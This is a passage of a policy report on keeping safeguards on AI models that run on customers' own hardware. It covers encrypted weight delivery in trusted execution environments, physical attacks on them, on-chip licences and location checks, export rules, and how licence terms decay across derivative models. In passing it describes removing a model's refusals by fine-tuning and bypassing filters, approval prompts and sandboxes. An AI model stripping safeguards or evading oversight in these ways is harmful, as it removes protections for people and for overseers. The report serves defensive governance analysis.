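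- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, put the loss on a B200 at about 1% to 3% with well-configured software. With standard software it was 30% to 40%.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low overhead figure, but they also publish a less favorable one. They trace the overhead to two sources. One is a fixed amount for each operation that the main processor starts, which matters less as batches grow. The other depends on how much encrypted traffic passes between GPUs. The protected mode did not affect the GPU's computing speed, energy use or usable memory.

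Fifteen people send few requests at once, so the small firm's batches would be small and its overhead probably towards the high end, though a coding agent's long prompts would reduce it. The firm might also need spare capacity, since *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that the larger of two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in protected mode. These drawbacks wouldn't deter a customer that wanted a model it couldn't get any other way.

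### Sending encrypted weights to a customer

Nvidia has published a reference architecture for delivering closed models to customers' own premises, using components from the software companies Canonical and Fortanix. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the exchange of keys in more detail. For the small firm, it might go like this:

1. The developer prepares a software image that contains a loader, a runtime and a filter. It encrypts the weights and sends the firm both files.
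2. The firm starts the image in a confidential virtual machine, with the GPU in protected mode.
3. The image generates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. It sends the public key to the developer's key server as part of a signed attestation statement.
4. The key server checks the statement. If the measurement matches the approved image, the server encrypts the key for the weights with the temporary public key and sends it back.
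5. The image opens that message with its private key, decrypts the weights into protected memory and answers requests through the filter.

If the administrator removes the filter, the measurement changes and the key server doesn't send the key. The firm can still run any other software on its server, but it can't run this model without the filter. The image can also block any weights that aren't approved.

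Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that every party be able to read the image's source code, and that each build the image independently and compare the results. The customer wants to know that the image won't leak customer data, and the developer wants to know that it won't leak the weights. The key server has to stay under the developer's control, because anyone who can edit its rules can approve a different image. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a similar design, in which the encrypted package can't be used until it reaches a verified TEE.

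These designs aim mainly to protect the developer's intellectual property, but they would also protect some safeguards. The filter stays on. The model also keeps its trained refusals, because the firm can't read or replace the weights and so can't fine-tune them itself. Any fine-tuning would have to happen inside the image, which could test the fine-tuned model before using it.

The approval prompt and the sandbox are harder to cover because they govern what happens after the model's output leaves the protected area and reaches the firm's files. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* leaves application logic, prompt handling and authorisation to whoever builds the agent, and treats that party as untrusted with the model's keys. The firm could therefore let its agent run every proposed command overnight without approval, and the protected model would have no way to detect this. A developer could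 put the agent program inside the image, but the firm would still control the tools the agent calls.

Encrypted delivery gives the developer back at least three of the seven powers that a model's host has over its users. The developer can revoke access, force an update to the filter, or retire the model by changing which images its key server accepts. A server that already holds the key can keep running the model until it restarts, so the approved image would need to request a fresh key periodically. The image could also limit the rate of requests.

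Nvidia's design leaves monitoring to the customer. The developer doesn't see the prompts or the answers, and the customer controls what the logs record and how long to keep them. That privacy is much of the reason to buy such a product, but it means that a developer moving a model from its own servers to a customer's loses most of its chance to notice misuse, investigate it and close the account.

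### Products and pilots in 2025 and 2026

Most commercial uses of TEEs protect customers' data from the company serving the model. Cohere, a Canadian developer, added this kind of encryption to its Model Vault service in September 2026. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the encryption is meant to stop Cohere and the cloud provider from seeing what a customer sends.

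Google has offered its closed Gemini models for customers' own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August that the product supported confidential computing on CPUs and GPUs. *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* (Buck) describes a 2026 preview that extended Gemini on this product to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Most of the publicity concerns prompts and fine-tuning data, but IT-Online reports that the same technology also protects sensitive code in the Gemini models from unauthorised access.

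Claude became available on customers' premises on December 2, 2026. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) explains that the customer provides space and power, while Amazon's cloud division, AWS, installs and operates the machines. AWS must also meet Anthropic's security requirements. Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026) lists Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku among the models, with Claude Fable in a limited number of regions. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way.

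These machines use Amazon's Nitro v7 isolation hardware, which Amazon says gives its operators no access to customers' work. Amazon also says Nitro v7 is one reason Anthropic allowed the arrangement, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (2026). So the best-known closed models can now run in a customer's building, but the customer isn't the administrator. Amazon names Akbank, a Turkish bank, and Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, among the interested organisations. Both have a good deal to lose if they are publicly accused of stealing a model.

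An open standard from OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, comes closer to the small firm's case. The Weight Custody Manifest, released in September 2026, is used to decide when and where a customer's machine may decrypt a developer's weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes OPAQUE's Imran Siddique as saying that it "protects the model from the customer", whereas existing products do the reverse. The developer can also withdraw access if the agreed conditions change.

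The standard is still a developer preview. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers, but Azure and Google Cloud hosted the AMD and Intel ones. The public demonstration runs as one ordinary program with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic without verifying a GPU's signature. They are a reasonable way to find mistakes in the code, but they provide no evidence about a server on a customer's premises.

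### The owner as the attacker

When a TEE protects a cloud tenant, it has to stop the provider's administrators from reading memory remotely. The provider's guarded buildings and its reputation protect the tenant against much of the remaining risk.

Nobody outside the small firm guards its server. The firm's administrator can take the machine off the network, experiment on it undisturbed for as long as they like, and try again if an experiment fails. The only people watching are the administrator's colleagues, who may have asked for the experiment.

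Manufacturers' own documents are fairly clear about this limit. Intel's 2026 paper sets out what its memory protection should achieve in a standard mode and in a stronger mode that adds a cryptographic check to each small block of memory:

| Protection | Against software | Against physical attack, standard mode | Against physical attack, stronger mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping data secret | Yes | Partial | Partial |
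| Detecting altered data | Yes | No | Partial |
| Detecting old data put back in place of new | Yes | No | No |

Nvidia's threat model covers a host administrator reading memory, somebody copying unencrypted weights from the disk, and standard debugging tools. It explicitly excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through things like timing. Yet Nvidia's reference architecture promises that a developer "retains exclusive control of model weights" on a customer's premises. That promise holds against a customer that uses only software. Cohere's *Security Model* also lists attacks that need deep physical access as a remaining risk, although Cohere's service mostly runs in the opposite direction.

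In 2025, researchers published low-cost physical attacks on current server-class trusted execution environments. AMD (2025) responded that it planned no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) said the research did not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope.

The security researcher Schneier (2025) rejects that answer in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. He accepts that the attacks require physical access but calls this "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, partly supports this view. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote its aim of making access by a machine's owner or operator no longer an "economically or logically viable attack".

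The manufacturers' position is defensible for a cloud tenant, since the provider's building gives some physical protection. It is much harder to defend when a vendor uses the same chips to hide something from the chips' owner, though Intel and AMD have told developers fairly plainly not to rely on them for this. The position also falls short of what a RAND report on securing model weights recommends. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic note, the report calls for TEEs that include protection against physical attack for models dangerous enough to attract the most capable thieves.

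### What still raises the cost

A physical attack is much harder than deleting a filter. The attacker needs the right skills, some equipment and a willingness to risk an expensive server. Those requirements are probably enough to deter an ordinary customiser like the small firm.

Making each machine expensive to break into protects weights less than it protects most secrets, because every customer has the same weights and one leaked copy can serve everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that each customer site has a 1% chance per year of leaking the weights, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, with 20 sites, and about 87% with 200. A developer can lower the risk by choosing its customers carefully, which is one reason to start with banks and oil companies.

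Encrypting each customer's copy with a different key would limit the damage from a stolen key but not from stolen weights, because every copy would decrypt to the same weights.

Revocation has a similar weakness, because it works only after a manufacturer or developer learns that someone has extracted a chip's signing key. They can then add the key to a list of revoked ones, and OPAQUE's key broker checks such a list before it releases anything. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the genuine hardware or from an attacker who has taken the key. Once the theft is discovered, revocation can stop the attacker from obtaining later models, but it can't retrieve weights the attacker has already decrypted.

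It also leaves the encrypted file on the customer's disk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that somebody could keep the file for years and wait for a way to open it. A two-year-old model may not be worth much, unless it contains dangerous knowledge that later public models lack.

A developer could also ship the server in a tamper-evident housing, with seals or sensors that show whether anyone has opened it. A seal reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it, so it helps only if an inspector checks it and can act on a break. The developer might inspect each site every few months and hold a deposit that the customer forfeits if a seal is broken. Sensors that erase the keys when the case opens would be better, because they act before the attacker can copy the weights. However, they would have to withstand an owner who can study a spare machine without a time limit, and an honest customer would need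 the vendor's help even for routine repairs such as replacing a failed fan.

Inspection suits the AWS arrangement better than the small firm's. AWS operates the machines, so it would probably notice if one went offline for an afternoon, and it has contracts with both the customer and Anthropic. From a distance, a machine taken offline for tampering looks much like one that has lost power, and under Nvidia's threat model the operator can always switch a machine off. But AWS could withhold the key until someone had inspected the server. The small firm could agree to similar inspections, but the cost might make a hosted model more attractive.

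These measures only need to protect the weights while they are worth stealing. If open-weight models stay 3 to 12 months behind closed ones, a year of protection from a combination of TEE, contract and inspection would cover most of that period. That seems achievable with a few dozen well-known customers but unlikely with thousands of anonymous ones. A developer worried that a model has a truly dangerous ability should be reluctant to send the weights to either group.

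### When the weights are already public

Encrypted delivery can't restrict an open-weight model, because the deployer already has the readable weights and doesn't need a key from a server to use them. The same is true of a closed model once its weights leak, even if all other copies remain inside protected hardware.

Nvidia makes the same distinction from a commercial point of view in its comparison of delivery methods. It says that running open weights on a customer's machine protects the customer's data but not the model provider's property, while confidential computing protects both. Encrypting a model file doesn't protect the developer's property if the developer has also published the file.

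TEEs can still be useful with an open-weight model. The small firm could rent a protected server to keep its code hidden from the cloud provider, or to prove to the hospital which wrapper it was running. If it fine-tuned an open model on its own code and installed the result at a client's office, it could also protect the tuned weights by encrypting them and releasing the key only to an approved image. OPAQUE's standard is partly for companies in that position. The client would have some trouble extracting what the firm had added, but could still download the original model and run it without a filter.

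## Licence keys and location checks built into chips

The largest open-weight models need processors that only a few companies design. If one of those companies built a licence check into its chips, a deployer who owned the chip, the model, the runtime and the wrapper could still need somebody else's signature to compute at full speed.

Most current proposals go back to two reports from January 2024. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a small secure module on each data-centre chip that could check permits and report on the chip's use. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND examined two designs: a permit that the owner has to renew, and a limit on which chips can exchange data at high speed.

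Both reports were mainly about export controls. The US government wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, but smugglers were getting them in anyway. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites one network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This focus on export controls helps explain why the designs are better at tracking chips than at assessing how people use them.

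### A permit that expires

RAND calls its first design offline licensing, because the chip can check its permit without an internet connection. It could work like this:

1. The factory gives each chip a unique identity and stores the licensor's public key in it. The licensor could be the manufacturer or a government agency.
2. The licensor signs a permit that names the chip and sets a limit, either a date or an amount of computing.
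3. The owner loads the permit, over a network or from a memory stick.
4. The chip checks the signature and the limit.
5. When the permit runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new one.

This is attestation in reverse: an outsider signs and the chip checks, so the owner can't write its own permit.

With 90-day permits, a stolen chip would work for at most 90 more days, and for 45 on average if thefts were spread evenly over the period. Shorter permits would reduce that time, but an honest owner who missed a renewal would lose the use of its server sooner. Gomes suggests that a missed renewal should restrict the chip's abilities without immediately shutting it down.

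Intel has already sold server processors with features that stay off until the customer buys a licence. Building a licence lock that withstands a determined owner is harder, for the same reasons that physical attacks are a problem for TEEs. Gomes thinks the main obstacle is getting chip companies to adopt such mechanisms. Chip licensing as a safety control was still a proposal in 2026.

### Working out distance from delay

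A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a nonce, as in attestation, and times how long the signed reply takes to arrive. The distance *d* between them then satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

where *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled. The division by two is there because the signal goes out and back.

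Suppose a landmark server in Singapore contacts a chip and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away. A more cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which gives 1,500 km. Hainan, an island in southern China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so by either calculation the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

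The owner can delay a chip's reply to the landmark but can't make it travel faster than light, so the chip can seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. This protection depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. If somebody extracted the key, another machine near the landmark could answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

A chip that is where it should be can also fail the test, because cables don't run in straight lines, and networks and signing add delay. At the speed of light in fibre, a reply after 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km of the landmark. That area includes both Malaysia and Shenzhen, so the test can't distinguish between them. A working system would need landmarks fairly near most large data centres and a second step, such as an inspection, for chips that keep failing.

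Location checks seem closer to use than licensing. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software to estimate which country a chip is in, partly from signal delay. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, nevertheless called the tracking in a proposed US law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it. Foster cosponsors the bill, has nothing in writing, and got no public confirmation from Nvidia. But his account fits the Reuters report, and the physics isn't in doubt. The checks' failure rate across hundreds of thousands of chips in ordinary use remains untested.

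### Link limits and programmable rules

RAND's second design, which it calls a fixed set, lets a chip exchange data at full speed only with a chosen group of other chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that constantly share results. If each chip could work closely with only a few dozen others, a buyer with thousands of them would still not have a machine suited to training such a model. The limit would hardly affect the small firm, whose eight GPUs would all belong to one group, or a misuser who only wanted to run a finished model on one server.

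In 2025, James Petrie and colleagues described a more ambitious design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. It puts a second processor, the guarantee processor, in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. The guarantee processor checks the chip's work against rules that authorised parties can update after the sale. It could also combine its records with those of other chips to prove, for example, that a developer trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the model. According to Gomes, the parties who set the rules could range from the chip's owner to a quorum of governments.

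FlexHEG's flexibility is useful because nobody knows which rules will make sense in five years, but it also makes the design harder to secure. Gomes notes that FlexHEG's designers expect early versions to trade off some security against how sophisticated the rules can be. Full versions would mostly require new chips.

### What the chip can't tell

The chip only multiplies numbers, and it does much the same multiplications for a bread recipe request as for a ransomware request of the same length. The requests differ in what the numbers stand for, which the chip has no built-in way to detect.

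| Mechanism | What it could enforce | What it would miss in the small firm's office |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licence | Who can keep using a chip, how long and how fast | Everything the firm does with a valid permit |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is, if somebody acts on the result | Everything the firm does at its declared address |
| Link limit | How many chips can work closely together | Any use of a single server |
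| FlexHEG | Rules about measurable features of a computation, such as its size | Harmful uses that resemble ordinary ones |

A chip could get round this by running only approved software that includes a filter. That would extend the arrangement for encrypted models to everything the owner computes. The firm would need approval before running any new wrapper it wrote, and perhaps even any model it fine-tuned. A licensor might accept that for a few very dangerous models, but applying it to all models would prevent most of what people use open-weight models for.

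Licences could still support other controls. If a court found that the firm had used its agent to attack people, the licensor could refuse to renew the licence, and the firm would lose the use of chips it owned and couldn't easily replace. But somebody would first have to discover the attack by other means.

### The US rule on remote access

US export controls long covered shipping chips but not renting them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the government had treated cloud computing this way since 2009. A Chinese company could therefore use chips it couldn't have imported by renting them in a Malaysian data centre.

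A new rule closed much of that gap on November 19, 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it has these main requirements:

- A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips within a country if it knows that they are for a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing to certain foreign companies. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.
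- A data centre that starts supplying such customers after it has received its chips also needs a licence. One that already supplied them before the rule must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".
- Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence wherever the computing goes. Buyers with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the seller files certain reports.
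- Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories have to investigate who their customers are and who owns them.

Systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops, are exempt from the data-centre requirement.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, whether in one data centre or across several linked ones. A server with eight H100s reaches about 1% of it.

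The rule relies on licences, customer checks and reports, not on features of the chip. Neither the summary from the Bureau of Industry and Security nor the two law firms' guides mention a compulsory on-chip mechanism. An earlier rule on sales to China, from January 2026, works similarly. Under it, the Bureau requires an independent laboratory to test each shipment and asks the applicant to list remote users in China and several other countries.

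A location check wouldn't identify who is using a chip. If a Beijing company rents a chip in Malaysia, the check will correctly show that the chip is in Malaysia. The data centre operator has to find out who the customer is.

### The chip bills before Congress

US law might soon require chip tracking. In early December 2026, Congress was considering adding three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, one of which, the Chip Security Act, deals with tracking. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported the plan in July.

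Its first version asked for more than the later ones. U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required exported chips to have location verification. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares that version with the one a House committee passed in March 2026:

| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
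| System for reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Government assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the assessment favours them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within two more years |

Rehman says she has no legal experience, but the bill text she quotes at length supports her reading. The bill defines a "chip security mechanism" as a software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism. Periodic inspections, company statements and timed signals all count. The Commerce Department chooses the mechanism, so the bill requires one for exported chips but doesn't require it to be in the chip. The version filed with the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June keeps the one-year deadline for a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has been illegally diverted.

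Commerce could meet that duty by sending inspectors, without requiring a signal from any GPU. Rehman persuasively objects that the text calls the inspections periodic but doesn't require them to be unannounced, so a smuggler could borrow the missing chips for the day of the inspection.

Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban American companies from selling chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The third bill, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking equipment. Neither bill proposes on-chip controls.

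All three had strong support. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them on December 3, and Faisal describes his approval as the last one needed. As of December 5, however, Congress had not passed the defence bill, and its final text could still change what Commerce has to do. The Chip Security Act would also cover only exports, so it would place no condition on an American firm with a server in its own office.

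### Chips instead of weights

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the broadest case for controls in chips. He argues that governments can't contain weights because anyone can copy a file, much as the US failed to contain encryption software in the 1990s. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that a few companies make and inspectors can count. He also argues that closing models would push people towards unmonitored channels and hurt countries that can't afford to train their own. He cites research that found public cloud services with GPUs in only 30 countries.

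He proposes three starting rules. Chips would keep a signed record of training runs above a set size, the most capable models would run only as registered copies on attested hardware, and chips would check in regularly with an oversight body.

The comparison with encryption and the point about poorer countries are both convincing, but the rules would miss much of what worries people about open weights. Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU hours to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, which is roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations on H100-class chips at typical efficiency. European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, some 3,000 times more. A threshold low enough to cover such a run would also cover a great deal of ordinary fine-tuning.

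Registering copies is also hard to combine with open release, since anyone who downloads the weights can load them onto an older chip that doesn't enforce the rule. Controlling chips works better than controlling weights for deciding who can train a very large model, but it is a poor way to keep safeguards on a model that somebody has already published.

### Backdoors and political abuse

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in an August 2025 post that kill switches and backdoors in chips would help hackers. Every added function gives engineers more chances to make mistakes, and a fault in the licensing module could let an attacker disable a hospital's servers. A thief with the licensor's signing key could issue permits to anyone.

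Supporters can reply that a location check needn't read the owner's data or be able to stop the chip, that an offline licence doesn't need a remote connection, and that publishing the design would let outsiders look for faults. These replies work fairly well for location checks but less well for licensing, because a licensor that can withhold a permit has a slow kill switch. Girish Sastry and colleagues proposed in 2024 that licensing instructions should need signatures from several parties, like the codes that control nuclear weapons. If the chip required three signatures out of five, for instance, one stolen key would not be enough to authorise an instruction.

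Even a perfectly secure licence could serve a bad purpose. A government might cut off a newspaper, a rival's companies or researchers it disliked. Gomes takes this seriously, and cites the researcher Jai Vipra's warning that surveillance tools tend to spread beyond their first use. He attaches four conditions to any system of this kind:

- No single government, company or regulator can slow down a chip, revoke its licence or restrict it to a region.
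- A tamper-evident log records every licence, check and penalty, and independent auditors can read it.
- The rules lapse unless the responsible bodies renew them.
- Civil society groups have formal seats in the oversight body, access to the logs and the right to challenge decisions before independent reviewers.

These are good conditions, and American law is far from meeting them. The Chip Security Act would let the US Commerce Secretary choose the mechanism after consulting three other members of the same government. A quorum also protects users only if the manufacturer can refuse its own government's order to bypass it, which American companies might find difficult.

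### Buyers who can go elsewhere

Gomes cites Lennart Heim, one of RAND's authors, who warned in 2024 that a remote off-switch could deter foreign buyers, even in allied countries. In July 2025, China's internet regulator cited American calls for tracking when it summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had backdoors. Nvidia said the chip had none.

The usual reply is that verification could open markets, because a government may let a seller ship more chips if the seller can show where they are. The Chip Security Act's findings mention larger and faster shipments to partners. This argument is plausible for a buyer in Malaysia that now needs a licence anyway, but less so for a buyer that can get adequate chips from a Chinese company without American conditions. Location checks burden a buyer less than expiring permits do, so they will probably be easier to sell.

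### Old chips and small models

The controls would not apply to chips already in use, which Gomes expects to keep running for years. He compares the transition to the phase-out of leaded petrol, where new rules took effect gradually as people replaced old equipment. If the world's total AI computing power doubled every year and all new chips had the controls, today's chips would make up an eighth of the total after three years. A government that wants to detect enormous training runs could tolerate that share, but it would still leave room for misuse, because a misuser needs only one old server.

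Many models don't need a server. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 1.4 terabytes at the same compression, about the combined memory of 18 H100s. Controls on data-centre chips could therefore affect people who want to run the largest open-weight models, at least while those models stay that large.

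But cheaper hardware can run increasingly capable models. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Regulators could extend licences to laptops and games consoles, but they would then control hundreds of millions of personal machines, and the objections about political abuse would be much harder to answer.

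## Licence terms that restrict how a model is used

A developer that publishes a model's weights can list prohibited uses in the licence, and the licence for the small firm's model includes such a list. No program on the server enforces the list, so the firm has nothing to switch off. The list affects the firm only if someone could detect a breach and penalise the firm for it, or if the firm believes someone could.

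### From acceptance to termination

Developers intend a use restriction to work like this:

1. The developer publishes the weights with a licence that permits copying and use, apart from a list of banned uses.
2. The deployer accepts the terms. To download Meta's Llama models from the official page, for example, a person has to click to agree.
3. Anyone who shares the model, or a derivative of it, passes the same terms on to the next user.
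4. If a deployer breaks the terms, its permission ends. The developer can tell it to stop using the model, and sue if it doesn't.

Either copyright or contract law could make these steps legally enforceable. Henderson and Lemley (2024) examine both under American law in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. A copyright owner can forbid copying, so it can also permit copying on conditions. Anyone who breaks a condition loses the permission, and any further copying infringes the copyright. A US appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that open-source software licences can work this way.

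Under a contract, the deployer promises to avoid certain uses in return for the download. A contract binds only the people who made it, whereas copyright holds against everyone, including people who never saw the licence. This difference matters because models change hands so often.

### Restricted and permissive licences

Developers of open-weight models mostly choose among these:

- Responsible-AI licences, often called RAILs, are standard texts that any developer can adopt. One of them, from 2022, forbids using an image model to give medical advice or interpret medical results.
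- Community licences are a company's own terms for its own models. Meta's Llama 2 licence banned using the model to improve most other language models. The Llama 3.1 licence dropped that ban but required the name of any derivative to start with "Llama". Llama 3.2's terms also forbid people to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures".
- Permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, allow any use. People who redistribute the work mainly have to keep the licence text and the copyright notice with it.

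Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, sorted the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026.

| Licence | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| Permissive | 61.4% |
| Custom licence that includes a use policy (Llama, RAILs, some DeepSeek models and others) | 17.8% |
| Google's Gemma terms, with a separate use policy | 3.4% |
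| Other licences | 2.4% |
| No explicit licence | 15.0% |

About a fifth of the most popular models therefore come with a use policy. The proportions are similar among less popular models. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted about 605,000 model licences on Hugging Face and found that 62.8% were permissive and 19.0% were licences written for machine learning, which often restrict use.

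Some developers publish a usage policy separately from a permissive licence. Alibaba has a policy for its Qwen models on its website, but it releases most of the models under Apache 2.0, and their Hugging Face pages don't mention the policy. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no legal room for such a policy because the licence grants broad rights without limiting what they are for, doesn't require anyone to accept it, and lists all the conditions for redistribution. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the 500, slightly more than the 17.8% whose custom licences include a use policy.

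### When an application uses the model

A restriction can reach later users only if people pass it on. Jewitt and colleagues checked how often that happens when programmers build a model into an application:

1. They collected the details of about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models from Hugging Face, up to April 22, 2025.
2. They took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python files that contained their names.
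3. They analysed the structure of each file to check that the program really loads the model and doesn't just mention it in a comment. This gave them 136,375 repositories and 6,999 models.
4. They ran a scanner over each repository's licence and notice files.
5. They compared the model's licence with the repository's, using a table of which licences conflict.

Of 362,424 steps from a model to an application, 128,568 (35.5%) dropped a restrictive clause or otherwise conflicted with the model's licence. In 85% of the conflicts, a model with a machine-learning licence went into a repository with a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of the steps from models with a machine-learning licence led to a repository with the same type of licence.

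The 35.5% rate depends heavily on the table of conflicts used. It was 3.2% with the European Commission's table and 1.1% with one from an earlier academic study. Jewitt and colleagues say traditional tables follow rules designed for conventional software, which don't capture the restrictions on use in AI licences. They read the AI licences themselves and found that they commonly require an application to include the model's original terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence. They added that duty to their table, and it seems to produce most of the extra conflicts.

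A repository's own licence is imperfect evidence that its owner breached that duty. The small firm could write a program that uses a Llama model, publish its own code under the MIT licence, and still comply by including Meta's terms in a separate file. Many programs don't contain the model but download it from Hugging Face when first run, and the wording of the licence determines whether the programmer must then pass on the terms. Licence labels on Hugging Face can also be wrong. Nobody checked what the applications do, so the study doesn't show that any of them put a model to a banned use.

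The 0.4% figure is harder to dismiss, because the scanner could detect several licences in one repository and so should have detected many of the projects that kept a copy of the model's terms. Machine-learning licences made up 0.2% of the licences it found. Few programmers seem to pass the terms on, whether or not they have to. This looks more like carelessness than defiance, because in 86.4% of the conflicts the researchers' software could find a different licence that would have solved the problem.

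### From one model to the next

Licence terms also disappear as people make new models from old ones. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used an October 2025 snapshot of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face to trace about a million links between models and their direct derivatives. It found 1,916 original models whose licences restrict harmful uses, and followed 133,812 descendants of these models for up to ten steps, counting each fine-tuning, merging or compression as one step.

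The share of descendants that still show the restriction in public halves about every 1.31 steps. If *h* is the number of steps and *R(h)* is that share, then

*R(h)* = (1/2)^(*h* / 1.31)

If a developer makes a chat model from its base model, a volunteer trains away the refusals, and someone else compresses the result for laptops, the compressed copy is three steps from the base model. With a half-life of 1.31 steps, about 20% of models at that distance still show the original restriction ((1/2)^(3/1.31) ≈ 0.20). Most of the altered models that 10a Labs counted were compressed copies of this sort, so a casual user who downloads one may never see the developer's terms.

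Xu and colleagues also asked how often an outsider could work out from public information whether a restriction applies. A model fails this test if its own licence is missing or unclear, if an ancestor's licence is missing, or if it merges parents with conflicting licences without explaining how the licences fit together. A model with clear evidence passes, even if that evidence shows that somebody wrongly relabelled a restricted model as permissive.

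| Steps from the original model | Share that an outsider could audit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 to 4 | Sometimes above 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 0.09 |

The decline isn't steady, and the low figure after one step shows that the problem starts with the first people who modify a model. The method may slightly overstate the problem. It treats a licence that isn't recognisably permissive or restrictive as missing, so a clear licence of another type would count as a failure.

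Xu and colleagues stress that their results concern what people can find out, and that a restriction may still apply in law when the licence is missing. But a deployer can hardly obey terms it has no way of discovering, and a developer would struggle to show that the deployer knew about them.

Merging has a small additional effect. When at least one parent had a restrictive licence and another didn't, 6.6% of merged models had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when every known parent licence was restrictive. The two groups differed in age, which could explain part of the gap.

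### Python packages and compulsory declarations

Ordinary software keeps its licence information much better. Xu and colleagues studied Python packages, starting from those under the GPL, a licence that requires derivatives to stay open on the same terms. They scored each later package's licence from 0 (fully permissive) to 1 (as strict as the GPL). The average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. An exponential curve with a half-life of 6.74 steps fits these figures poorly because the decline mostly stops.

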